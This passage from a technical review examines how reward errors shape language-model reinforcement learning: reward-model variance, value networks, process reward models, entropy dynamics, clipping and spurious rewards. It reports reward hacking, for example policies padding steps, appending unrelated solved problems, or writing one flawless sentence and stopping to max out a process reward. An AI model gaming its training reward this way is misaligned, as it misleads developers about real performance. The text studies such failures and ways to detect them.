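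On AlpacaFarm, ordinary Dr. GRPO left both policies worse than before training. SignCert-PO did better than Dr. GRPO in five of the six rows, but several gains were small compared with the variation between seeds. For Pythia 1B, where the gain was largest, the share of wrong signs grew during Dr. GRPO training and stayed lower with SignCert-PO. With a very weak KL penalty, both methods collapsed.

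For every method, Ono and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best win rate under the gold model, which a developer with only a proxy couldn't do. The radius measures how easily changes to the reward model's head flip an advantage's sign, so a wrong sign can still have a large radius. If a reward model strongly overrates a phrase, small changes to its head won't flip the sign, and SignCert-PO will leave most of the error in place. No experiment covered reasoning tasks, where an exact checker could count the wrong signs directly.

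### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Developers usually evaluate a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks correctly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that accuracy isn't enough, because the scores must also differ sufficiently between responses that the policy is likely to write.

For a policy that solves half its problems, one reward model might give every correct response 0.505 and every wrong one 0.495, while another gives 1 and 0. Both have perfect accuracy, but the variance of the first model's scores is 10,000 times smaller. Razin and colleagues show that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so the lower bound on that time is about 22 times larger with the first model.

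They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. For example, with 100 possible responses, a reward model that puts the best response first and ranks the other 99 in reverse order gets only 2% of pairs right. Training can still find the best response quickly if the model scores it far above the rest. The reward variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model that separates one policy's responses well may give nearly equal scores to another's.

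In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that a proxy reward could lead to better results than the true reward if its scores varied more. Accuracy still matters, because high variance speeds up optimization and a less accurate reward model is more likely to steer it in the wrong direction.

GRPO complicates the result because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges small differences in score. Scores of 0.505 and 0.495 produce the same GRPO advantages as 1 and 0. In theory, the slowdown should therefore matter most for methods without the division, such as Dr. GRPO, although Razin and colleagues state that their conclusions also hold for GRPO. If the reward model's errors are also around 0.01, the division enlarges them just as much.

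### What a value network learns from a wrong reward

PPO's value network doesn't provide an independent check on the reward, because it learns from the same scores. Ono and colleagues, for example, define the value function as the policy's expected score under the proxy reward model. For a state $s$, the squared error that training minimises splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde r - V(s))^2 \mid s\big] = \text{Var}(\tilde r \mid s) + \big(\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid s] - V(s)\big)^2.$$

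The first part of the value loss is the variation in the observed reward that cannot be predicted from $s$. The second part is zero when $V(s)$ equals the average observed reward. The intended reward $r^*$ appears in neither part, so a falling value loss shows only that the network predicts the observed reward better.

The value loss can be low even when the reward model makes systematic errors, the more dangerous kind. Suppose a reward model gives 0.9 to every response that opens with a particular confident phrase, whether or not the answer is right. Once the phrase appears, the value network can predict the reward exactly. By contrast, if a checker randomly rejects 20% of correct responses, the reward for a response known to be correct has a variance of $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$, and no value network can bring the loss on such responses below that.

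The value network can also direct credit to the phrase. Suppose it predicts a reward of 0.5 before the phrase and 0.9 after it. With $\gamma = 1$ and the smoothing constant of generalised advantage estimation set to 0, a token's advantage is the predicted reward after it minus the predicted reward before it. If the phrase were a single token, it would get +0.4 and the rest of the response would get about zero. GRPO would give every token in the response the same advantage. More precise credit assignment thus helps the policy learn what the reward model overrates as well as what makes an answer correct.

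A developer can check whether the value network has learned the reward model's error by comparing the network's predictions with an oracle reward on a sample of responses. For example, a network that predicts 0.9 on responses that are correct 30% of the time has learned the error.

### Process reward models as the training signal

Process reward models score each reasoning step and are meant to assign credit more precisely. But according to Pan and colleagues, models trained with a separate correct-or-wrong label for each step may still give high scores to later steps that build on an early mistake.

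The method of combining step scores creates more ways to raise the reward. Suppose a solution has three steps scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. Their average is 0.70, but adding three trivial steps scored 0.95 each raises it to 0.83. Using the lowest step score as the reward removes the benefit of padding but favours responses with few steps that could go wrong.

Both patterns occur in training. *ScalePRM* (2025) used a reward weighted 40% on the average step score and 60% on an overall verdict, and found that reward and the number of steps rose together. Without strict format rules, policies also attempted the given problem, failed, and then appended an unrelated problem they could solve, and the reward model gave the whole response full marks.

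The lowest-score rule led to the opposite behaviour in *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026). The paper trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 2024 AIME problems, using only a process reward model's scores. One reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, checks for wrong steps, and the response's reward was its lowest step score. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The policy wrote a single sentence, which contained no mistake, announcing that it would solve the problem step by step, and then stopped.

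The other reward model, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, and the reward was its score at the final step. This reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but the policy's solutions, though elaborate, never exceeded 4% accuracy. To find out why the reward rose, Tiwari and colleagues had solutions to the 2025 AIME reworded without changing the mathematics.

| Responses scored by the Skywork model | Average reward |
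|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |

Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The remaining 57% shows that part of the gain came from something other than wording, which could include wrong mathematics that the reward model failed to detect. Accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero, so the remainder isn't a measure of better reasoning.

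An audit before training would have missed the dependence on wording, because rewording ordinary solutions lowered the larger Skywork model's average score by only 0.02. The other weakness was easier to see in advance. Removing the question lowered the Qwen reward model's average score by only 0.07, and a model that hardly uses the question has little basis for rejecting a response that doesn't answer it.

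The policy was also very weak on these problems, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce. The accuracy figures therefore don't show how the same reward models would perform on problems the policy can often solve. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) suggests that reward hacking also affects larger policies. Training on a supervised process reward model led to hacking in every Qwen2.5 model tested, even when a verifiable reward covered 10% of the data. With a reward model trained without supervision, the hacking in Qwen2.5-7B was milder, and the policy wrote one correct step of the solution and then stopped.

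Process rewards may still help early in training. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), agents learned to edit videos from an outcome reward plus a judge's scores for individual turns. When the weight on the turn scores was fixed, those scores kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell, possibly because the agents spent too many of their limited turns on inspection and reflection, which the judge rewarded. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 mitigated the problem. Similarly, for Wang's agents, the only schedule that avoided collapse withdrew the prediction reward while success was still improving.

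### What learned scores add

The sensitivity that causes these distortions is also the main reason to use a learned score. When all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong, exact match gives them the same score, even if three of them set up the right equation and only made arithmetic errors. Yan and colleagues make the same point about failed proofs, which may contain useful partial reasoning. A reward model that scores the three better attempts above the others gives the policy a signal to learn from. When all eight answers are correct, it can score the clearest one highest.

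The relevant measure is therefore the reward model's accuracy on pairs of responses from the current policy that are both correct or both wrong. A model with high overall accuracy can still rank these pairs poorly, because telling a correct answer from an obviously wrong one is easier than ranking two wrong answers. Converting scores to a yes or no, as El Mansouri and colleagues did to correct for estimated error rates, discards most of this ranking.

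In a group of two, GRPO gives the higher-scoring response an advantage of +1 and the other −1. Suppose exact match scores both responses the same, so their advantages are zero. If a reward model ranks such pairs correctly 60% of the time, the better response gets an average advantage of $0.6 - 0.4 = +0.2$, which is an improvement if the errors are random. At 50% accuracy the average is also zero, but each update still uses advantages of ±1, so the policy drifts on noise, whereas exact match would not change it.

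## How reward errors change policy entropy and what entropy curves can show

A reward error affects policy entropy because it changes the advantages, which determine what responses become more likely. Whether the error raises or lowers entropy depends on how likely the policy already was to write the incorrectly rewarded response.

### How an advantage changes entropy

For simplicity, treat a prompt as a single choice between a few complete answers. A language model gives each answer $a$ a score $z_a$, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

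$$\pi_a = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}.$$

An update changes each logit by a small amount $\Delta z_a$. Adding the same amount to every logit would leave the probabilities unchanged, so only differences from the average change matter. To first order,

$$\Delta \pi_a = \pi_a\left(\Delta z_a - \sum_b \pi_b\,\Delta z_b\right).$$

Entropy is $-\sum_a \pi_a \log \pi_a$. Its first-order change is $-\sum_a \Delta\pi_a \log \pi_a$, because the remaining term, $-\sum_a \Delta\pi_a$, is zero when probabilities always sum to one. Substituting the expression for $\Delta\pi_a$ gives

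$$\Delta H \approx -\text{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}(\log \pi_a,\ \Delta z_a).$$

The last step is to connect the logits to the reward. A natural-gradient step measures the size of an update by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, instead of how much it changes the parameters. With learning rate $\eta$, it changes each logit by $\eta A_a$, so

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}(\log \pi_a,\ A_a).$$

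The covariance is positive when more likely answers have higher advantages. Reinforcing likely answers therefore lowers entropy, and reinforcing unlikely ones raises it. An ordinary policy gradient step changes each logit by $\eta\,\pi_a A_a$, so $\pi_a A_a$ replaces $A_a$ in the formula, which gives likely answers extra weight. Cui and colleagues give both versions of the formula in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*.

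### One false positive among three answers

Suppose the policy gives three answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the second is correct. The entropy is 0.90. With a perfect checker, the average reward is 0.3, so the advantages (reward minus mean) are −0.3, +0.7 and −0.3. The average advantage is zero, so the covariance is the average of $A \log \pi$:

$$0.6(-0.3)(-0.51) + 0.3(0.7)(-1.20) + 0.1(-0.3)(-2.30) = -0.09.$$

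Entropy rises by about $0.09\eta$ because the correct answer is not the most likely one, so the update spreads the probability more evenly.

Suppose the checker also accepts the first answer. The average reward is then 0.9 and the advantages become +0.1, +0.1 and −0.9. The covariance is +0.14, so entropy changes by about $-0.14\eta$, which means one false positive has reversed the sign of the change. The sign also reverses with an ordinary policy gradient step, where entropy changes by $+0.06\eta$ without the false positive and $-0.02\eta$ with it.

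Without division by the standard deviation, each accepted answer separately adds $-\eta\,\pi_a(\log\pi_a + H)$ to the change in entropy. This term is negative if $\pi_a$ is greater than $e^{-H}$, which is 0.41 here, and positive if $\pi_a$ is smaller. The table gives every combination in which the checker accepts one or two answers.

| Answers accepted | Change in entropy |
|---|---|
| Second (the correct reward) | $+0.09\eta$ |
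| First | $-0.23\eta$ |
| Third | $+0.14\eta$ |
| First and second | $-0.14\eta$ |
| Second and third | $+0.23\eta$ |
| First and third | $-0.09\eta$ |

So a false positive lowers entropy when the wrong answer is common and raises it when the wrong answer is rare. Responses that trigger an exploitable error are often rare at first. By this formula, entropy should rise while the policy is learning to produce them and fall only once they have become common. A developer who watches only for falling entropy could miss the start of the exploitation.

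With random errors, the expected reward is $\rho^+ + Jr^*$. The constant $\rho^+$ has zero covariance with any variable, so the expected change in entropy is $J$ times the change under correct rewards, and it keeps the same sign as long as $J$ is positive. At $\rho^+ = 0.1$ and $\rho^- = 0.2$, the $+0.09\eta$ in the example becomes $+0.06\eta$.

The direction in which entropy moves in one step is also a poor guide to its final value. If natural-gradient training continues with the correct reward, entropy rises slightly, from 0.90 to 0.92, until the second answer's probability reaches 40%, then falls to zero as that probability approaches 100%. If the checker keeps accepting the first two answers, the third disappears and the other two keep their ratio of two to one. Entropy then falls from the start but settles at 0.64, higher than with the correct reward, even though only a third of answers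 are correct.

### Accuracy and entropy in eleven models

Cui and colleagues measured how entropy and accuracy change together in runs with verifiable rewards. They trained eleven base models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeekMath families, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and code. Because the families differed in initial reasoning ability, the researchers gave them data of different difficulty to keep training stable. They used no entropy bonus or KL penalty.

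Entropy fell sharply at the start of every run and then kept declining towards zero, while accuracy on validation problems rose quickly and levelled off. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, the shares were 94% and 93%.

Two coefficients were enough to describe the relationship within a run:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b.$$

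$R$ is validation accuracy, $H$ is entropy, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. With illustrative values of $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.6$, accuracy rises from 33% to 44% as entropy falls from 1.0 to 0.5, but only another 6.5 points as entropy falls from 0.5 to 0. Accuracy can't exceed $b - a$, here 50%, because entropy can't fall below zero. Cui and colleagues conclude that the policy gains performance by losing entropy and that the ceiling is predictable.

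The fit alone is weak evidence that entropy is traded for accuracy. Both change quickly at first and slowly later, so a smooth curve could fit them even if the loss of entropy didn't cause the gain in accuracy. A forecasting test is more impressive. The researchers fitted the curve to only the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and predicted accuracy over the next 200, with a typical error of 0.9 points on mathematics and 1.2 on code. However, the curve predicts accuracy from entropy, so forecasting accuracy at a particular step requires knowing the entropy at that step.

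They also checked the covariance formula on Qwen2.5-7B, using GRPO without clipping and treating each whole response as one action. The covariance stayed positive throughout and tracked the fall in entropy. It was larger on easy prompts, where the model's most likely answers are usually right, than on hard ones.

#### Limiting the tokens with the highest covariance

A very small share of tokens accounts for most of the effect. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance term averaged 0.003 over all tokens but 5.65 over the top 0.02%. Cui and colleagues built two methods on this observation. Clip-Cov randomly selects tokens with a high covariance term, about 0.02% of all tokens, and removes them from the update. KL-Cov keeps the tokens with the highest covariance terms in the update but penalises changes to their probabilities.

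The table shows the average scores that the paper gives for seven mathematics benchmarks, and the 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 |
| GRPO with the upper clip bound at 0.28 | 38.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 32.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 |

These averages aren't simple means of the seven scores. On the smaller model, the simple mean is 41.7 for Clip-Cov and 41.1 for KL-Cov, which reverses their order, so their ranking on that model is uncertain. Both still beat GRPO.

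When GRPO's entropy had levelled off, KL-Cov's was more than ten times as high. But high entropy alone did not improve accuracy. An ordinary entropy bonus had almost no effect at small weights and made entropy explode at a weight of 0.01. At 0.005 it held entropy steady without improving accuracy. A KL penalty towards the starting model also stabilised entropy, but accuracy got worse.

Neither method distinguishes correct rewards from wrong ones. A token has a high covariance term if it is likely and its response has a high advantage, or if it is unlikely and its response has a low advantage. The second case includes an unlikely token in a correct solution that the checker wrongly rejected. Limiting the update on that token would help, but the same rule also limits the penalty on unlikely tokens in solutions that are wrong.

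### What a faulty reward would do to the fit

The fit comes from runs with verifiable rewards, so applying it to a faulty reward is an inference. Random errors mostly shrink the average update, so they should slow the policy's movement along the curve without shifting the curve much. However, the extra randomness in each update could reduce entropy somewhat without improving accuracy.

Systematic false positives should move the policy off the curve that relates entropy to accuracy. In the three-answer example, entropy passes through 0.64 during training with the correct reward, when 77% of answers are correct, but training with the false positive settles at the same entropy with 33% correct. A curve fitted to runs with exact rewards would therefore greatly overestimate the accuracy of the faulty run.

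The choice of $R$ determines whether a developer can see the fault. If the developer plotted the observed reward, the faulty run would look like a successful trade of entropy for performance, because the reward rises from 0.9 to 1.0 as entropy falls. To see the fault, the developer would have to plot accuracy under a trusted checker.

However, a run can depart from the curve without any reward error. Cui and colleagues say that the relationship may not be universal, because other researchers found different entropy patterns with other models and with training data that the current policy didn't generate. One result also suggests that a learned reward signal doesn't necessarily change the curve. On Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO, PRIME and a third algorithm followed the same curve, although PRIME trains a process reward model alongside the policy. The result doesn't show how often that reward model was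 wrong, so it doesn't test the effect of reward errors.

### Gains in accuracy without a fall in entropy

If a model could gain accuracy only by losing entropy, keeping its entropy high would limit its accuracy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They measured the model's entropy on 1,000 prompts before training and used it as a floor. Whenever entropy fell below the floor, they added an entropy bonus and increased it until entropy recovered.

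Entropy fell sharply, then recovered and fluctuated around its starting value. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept improving and ended higher than in the run without the bonus, where entropy collapsed and accuracy levelled off early. So, at least for this model, improving accuracy did not require giving up entropy. A fixed entropy bonus failed to help in the earlier study, but that study used a different model, and an adjustable bonus avoids having to choose one weight for the whole run.

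Jin and colleagues then compared entropy with accuracy on seven benchmarks. The table gives rank correlations, where +1 means that higher entropy always goes with higher scores and −1 means that it always goes with lower scores.

| Benchmark | Average of 64 attempts | At least one of 64 correct |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | +0.42 | +0.13 |
| AIME 2025 | +0.05 | +0.25 |
| MATH-500 | +0.09 | +0.46 |
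| AMC 2023 | −0.13 | +0.59 |
| Minerva Math | −0.15 | +0.57 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | −0.89 | −0.19 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | +0.63 | −0.32 |

On the mathematics benchmarks, entropy had little consistent relationship with average accuracy but a positive one with pass@64. This fits the idea that entropy reflects how many different solutions a policy can still produce. The pattern does not hold outside mathematics, where the strongest correlation in the table is negative. Training used only mathematics problems, so the last two rows also measure how well the training transferred.

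Low entropy was also associated with worse calibration. Before training, the model gave correct responses higher probabilities than wrong ones. GRPO raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap between them. Deliberately lowering entropy made the narrowing worse, while an entropy bonus reduced it. A low-entropy policy's confidence is therefore a poor indicator of whether its answers are right.

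Training on smaller and less varied sets of problems also generally lowered entropy, yet a model trained on about 600 problems performed roughly as well as one trained on about 17,000. Two developers with equally good checkers and similar final scores could therefore see quite different entropy curves.

### Which responses the entropy belongs to

Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 8,000 mathematics problems using six objectives. These were GRPO, DAPO, Clip-Cov, KL-Cov, EP-GRPO, which uses the model's uncertainty to adjust advantages, and GTPO, which limits the entropy growth caused by penalising confident responses. The rest of the training set-up was the same within each model size. The table shows MATH-500 results for a single answer, generated by always choosing the most likely token, and for pass@64.

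| Objective | 3B, single answer | 3B, pass@64 | 7B, single answer | 7B, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.6% | 92.8% | 36.0% | 94.8% |
| GRPO | 63.8% | 93.0% | 71.8% | 93.0% |
| DAPO | 64.4% | 91.2% | 77.2% | 92.6% |
| Clip-Cov | 65.4% | 93.2% | 72.8% | – |
| KL-Cov | 62.6% | 93.6% | 68.6% | 94.0% |
| EP-GRPO | 61.4% | 93.2% | 73.2% | 94.8% |
| GTPO | 61.0% | 85.6% | 71.0% | 89.6% |

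The objectives ranked differently by entropy than by accuracy. GTPO drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet its single-answer accuracy was only 0.8 points below GRPO's on the larger model. At 3 billion parameters, Clip-Cov ended with one of the lowest entropies and the highest average score across five benchmarks. KL-Cov kept more entropy late in training and scored 4.4 points lower on that average.

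GTPO did worse on pass@64 than every other objective and the untrained model. Someone who looked only at single answers would have concluded that the lost entropy was harmless.

Yu and colleagues used one random seed and one model family. A few problems can also shift their five-benchmark averages, because each problem in a 30-problem AIME set is worth 3.3 points of that set's score. The results are enough to show that objectives can't be reliably ranked by entropy, but they don't establish which objective is best.

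Part of the explanation lies in how researchers calculate average token entropy. It is a weighted sum over correct and wrong responses:

$$H_{\text{token}} = p\,H_{\text{correct}} + (1-p)\,H_{\text{wrong}}.$$

Suppose the average entropy is 0.2 in correct responses and 0.4 in wrong ones. If accuracy rises from 30% to 70% and both averages stay the same, the overall average falls from 0.34 to 0.26 only because the policy makes fewer mistakes.

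Failed responses had higher entropy than successful ones in all 12 of the final models that Yu and colleagues examined. The difference held when they compared successful and failed responses to the same questions, with confidence intervals that excluded equality in 10 of the 12 cases. But the checker determined which responses counted as successful. If a checker accepts many wrong responses, their entropy is included in the successful group, so when the reward is suspect, separating the two groups requires a trusted measure of correctness.

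They also sorted correct solutions by method, leaving out those that a model judge marked as having invalid reasoning. The effective number of methods is $e^{H}$, where $H$ is now the entropy over methods. Two equally common methods count as 2, while a 90-to-10 split counts as 1.38. After training, every model's effective number of methods was lower, at between 83.7% and 99.9% of its original value. GTPO kept the fewest at both model sizes. Models that kept more methods tended to have higher pass@64, but with only five or six models per size, this pattern needs further testing.

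#### How far the covariance formula holds up

The same study compared predicted and actual changes in entropy between neighbouring checkpoints. The formula predicted the correct sign in 42 of 44 cases, with a typical error of 12.7% in size. This tests the version with $\Delta z$, which uses the actual logit changes. That version is a first-order approximation for any update, whatever its cause, so the agreement mainly shows that the logit changes were small enough for the approximation to work. It does not show how much of each entropy change came from correct rewards, reward errors or clipping.

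One run also shows why entropy should be tracked alongside other measurements. Clip-Cov on the 7-billion-parameter model failed late in training, and the table gives its result from before the failure. Between steps 3,600 and 4,000, responses grew until they reached the length limit, the share with a boxed answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%, and validation accuracy dropped from 60.8% to 0.2%. Almost every response then failed, so most groups gave no signal that could help the policy recover. The problem was directly visible in response length and the share of boxed answers.

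*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of reinforcement learning runs, describes similar cases. Runs without Clip-Cov kept their entropy, but their accuracy zigzagged. One run with Clip-Cov did well early, but then its response length collapsed. In another group of runs, the account describes low entropy as productive sharpening. These are brief labels for individual runs, but they agree with the controlled comparison.

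### How clipping changes entropy without any signal from the reward

All the effects so far come from the advantages. The clipping bounds in PPO and GRPO also change entropy, and Park, Kim and colleagues separate the two in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*. For a natural-gradient step, their result takes this form, leaving out a factor for how often the policy visits each position:

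$$\Delta H \approx \eta\left[-\text{Cov}(\log\pi, A) + L - U\right].$$

The first term is the covariance from before. $L$ is the effect of the lower bound, which stops further reductions in the probability of a penalised token, and $U$ is the effect of the upper bound, which stops further increases for a reinforced one.

Both $L$ and $U$ are positive if the clipped tokens are rare, as they usually are. As the DAPO report points out, the upper bound mainly restricts unlikely tokens, which keeps entropy down. The lower bound also acts mainly on unlikely tokens, because a token with probability 0.99 would have to fall to 0.79 to reach it, while one with probability 0.001 only has to fall to 0.0008. It keeps entropy up by limiting further reductions in the probability of these tokens.

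This depends on the very uneven token distributions of trained language models. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the most likely token had a probability of at least 0.99 at 63% of positions before reinforcement learning and at 86% after 360 steps. When Park and colleagues started from random weights, which make every token about equally likely, entropy stayed almost constant.

To remove the covariance term, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with rewards set by a fair coin flip. These rewards are unrelated to the response, so on average only $L$ and $U$ remain. As predicted, tightening the lower bound raised entropy and tightening the upper bound lowered it. With both bounds at the usual 0.2, the upper bound had the larger effect and entropy fell. Training on random rewards also lowered entropy in Llama and OLMo models, although the accuracy gains sometimes seen with such training appear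 mainly in Qwen models.

A further test used true rewards and a standard optimiser. After one update to Qwen2.5-3B, the researchers copied the model and the optimiser's internal state, then applied a second update under each of four clipping settings. They measured entropy on the same stored text each time.

| Clipping in the second update | Entropy relative to no clipping |
|---|---|
| Lower bound only | +0.00054 |
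| Upper bound only | −0.00157 |
| Both | −0.00094 |

The changes are tiny because they come from a single update, but a run has thousands of updates. The copies differed only in clipping, so this is clearer causal evidence than we have for any other source of entropy change.

Jin and colleagues found compatible results over whole training runs with true rewards. Of the settings they tried, entropy collapsed most when they loosened the lower bound to 0.28, while tightening it to 0.12 preserved more entropy than the default. Removing both bounds also kept entropy above the default, as expected if the upper bound normally has the larger effect. Together, these results count against Zhou and colleagues' suggestion that the lower bound contributes to a general rise in confidence.

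The number of updates per batch also matters, because no token can reach a bound before the first update. With the default bounds, entropy fell faster with two or four updates per batch than with one. With the upper bound raised to 0.28, entropy rose instead, and it rose faster with more updates. The extra updates also increased training reward, but average accuracy on the mathematics tests improved by less than one point and pass@64 declined.

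Clipping only partly explains entropy collapse. Entropy also fell when Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B without clipping. When Park and colleagues removed only the upper clipping bound, entropy rose with random rewards but fell with true ones. However, the random-reward runs used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and the true-reward runs used a 3-billion-parameter model, so this isn't a controlled comparison of rewards.

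The effect on exploration can be substantial. Removing the upper bound for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct raised average pass@32 on four mathematics benchmarks from 53.5% to 58.5%, while average single-attempt accuracy barely changed, from 38.0% to 38.2%. Removing the lower bound reduced both, to 50.2% and 35.6%. Each figure averages three runs, and the differences in single-attempt accuracy are within the variation between runs.

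### Rubric rewards and test rewards for a coding agent

A comparison of two rewards on the same task may not show how reward error affects entropy. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 3.5 9B to fix issues in real software, with 250 training tasks in each of three splits. One version of the training, TMax, let the agent finish and rewarded it if its patch passed the tests. The other, CER, stopped the agent after 40 turns, and a model judge scored the unfinished work against a rubric for that task. GPT-5.6 Sol had written the rubrics by comparing earlier successful and failed attempts.

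| Training | Reward | Turns used in the update | Issues resolved in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 44.5% |
| TMax | Tests | All | 49.7% |
| TMax-40 | Tests | First 40 | 49.8% |
| CER | Rubric | First 40 | 51.6% |

The judge's scores and the test results ranked pairs of attempts the same way only 60.9% of the time. This figure is not the judge's accuracy, because tests can also be wrong and an attempt that looks promising at turn 40 can still fail later. The confidence intervals cover variation between evaluation samples but not between training runs, so the 1.9-point advantage is tentative.

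Average entropy can't isolate reward error here, because the two versions cover different parts of the agent's work. Yao and colleagues report an average of 0.399 per token over turns 1 to 40 and 0.312 over turns 41 to 80. If both halves had the same number of tokens, the average over all 80 turns would be 0.356. A log that stopped at turn 40 would show an average 12% higher than that for the same policy.

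TMax-40 removes that difference from the update, but others remain. Under TMax, the tests gave every attempt the same reward in 34.3% of groups, so those groups provided no signal, while CER discarded only 9.9% of its groups. Rubric scores are graded, and the agent's later turns can affect a test result but not a rubric score. A gap in entropy between CER and TMax-40 could therefore come from denser feedback, graded scores, the exclusion of later turns from rubric scores, or the judge's mistakes.

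None of the entropy experiments described here changes only the reward errors. Cui and colleagues varied the model, the algorithm and the data; Jin and colleagues varied clipping, updates and data; and Yu and colleagues varied the objective. The coin-flip experiments come closest, but they replace the reward entirely and use a different model from the runs with true rewards. The effect of a realistic false positive on an entropy curve is therefore a prediction from the covariance formula and still needs a direct test. This would involve training the same model on the same prompts with the same clipping, adding chosen errors to an exact checker, and recording entropy and the oracle reward together.

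### Telling the causes of a fall apart

Entropy can fall because the policy is making fewer mistakes, losing alternative correct solutions, or exploiting a reward error, or because the clipping bounds are suppressing rare tokens. The table shows what other measurements should look like in each case. These patterns are inferences from the mechanisms above, and a run can have more than one of these causes.

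| Cause | Observed reward | Oracle reward | Pass@$k$ for large $k$ | Entropy split by true correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer mistakes | Rises | Rises | Steady or rises | Can stay the same in both groups |
| Fewer correct methods | Steady or rises | Steady or rises | Falls | Falls in correct responses |
| Exploited reward error | Rises | Stalls or falls | Often falls | Falls in wrong responses that the checker accepts |
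| Clipping | No particular change | No particular change | May fall | Can fall in both groups |

The oracle reward is the most useful addition because it distinguishes an exploited reward error from the other causes. Regular independent checks on a large enough random sample of accepted responses can reveal a growing gap between the training reward and the oracle reward, so the oracle doesn't have to score every response.

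Pass@$k$ also depends on an accurate checker, even more than average accuracy does. Suppose a policy never solves a certain problem and the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers at random. The observed accuracy is 10%, but the observed pass@16 is $1 - 0.9^{16} \approx 81\%$. Pass@16 counts the problem as solved if the checker accepts any of the sixteen attempts, so a policy that has lost all its correct methods could still appear to have broad coverage.

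Measuring entropy separately for correct and incorrect responses helps distinguish a drop caused by fewer mistakes from one caused by less variety. But token entropy can fall in correct responses just because the policy has settled on one wording. Finding out whether the policy has dropped whole methods requires sorting the correct solutions by approach, as Yu and colleagues did, or at least checking whether pass@$k$ has also fallen.

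Clipping is the easiest cause to test directly. A developer can copy a checkpoint, apply the same update with and without each clipping bound, and compare the resulting entropy. The comparison should use the same stored text for every copy, because entropy on freshly sampled responses also changes with their length and with the fraction that are wrong.

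## What training on random and wrong rewards reveals

Random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. If each response is accepted with probability $\gamma$, whether or not it is correct, then $\rho^+ = \gamma$ and $\rho^- = 1-\gamma$, so $J$ is zero for any $\gamma$ and the equation for random errors predicts no learning. If test accuracy rises anyway, the cause must be the optimiser, something the model learned in pretraining, the prompt or the test itself. Random rewards are therefore a useful control because they show how large a gain a developer could see with a checker that cannot distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

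### Large gains without a working checker

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps on DeepScaleR, a collection of competition mathematics problems. They replaced the correct reward with progressively worse ones. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training, and the table shows the gains in percentage points.

| What earned a reward of 1 | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
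|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 | +15.3 |
| The untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | +27.1 | – |
| The correct answer, with a single training problem | +26.0 | – |
| The untrained model's most common answer, only on problems where it was wrong | +24.1 | +10.2 |
| A coin flip | +21.4 | +10.2 |
| Any answer in a LaTeX box | +13.8 | +10.3 |

Rewarding responses by coin flip produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Reward probabilities $\gamma$ from 0.001 to 0.7 all led to gains of 15 to 20 points on MATH-500, though at different speeds. At 0.001, only 1.6% of groups of 16 responses contain a rewarded one.

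The result in the fourth row is more surprising than the coin-flip result. On those problems the checker rejects every correct response and accepts a common mistake, so $J$ is negative and the equation predicts a decline. But the equation treats each prompt separately, so it leaves out anything the policy learns from one problem that helps on others, such as finishing its answer in the expected format.

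Most of these gains disappeared in other model families. Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one, which produced gains less reliably. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse with random and wrong rewards. The gains also shrank on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models. Rewards other than the correct one changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score there by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

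### A habit from pretraining

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model writing code in its answers more often. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500 contained Python code followed by made-up output, since the model couldn't run the code. These answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with the weak and wrong rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more. With correct rewards, the share also rose at first, then fell as the model got better at reasoning in words.

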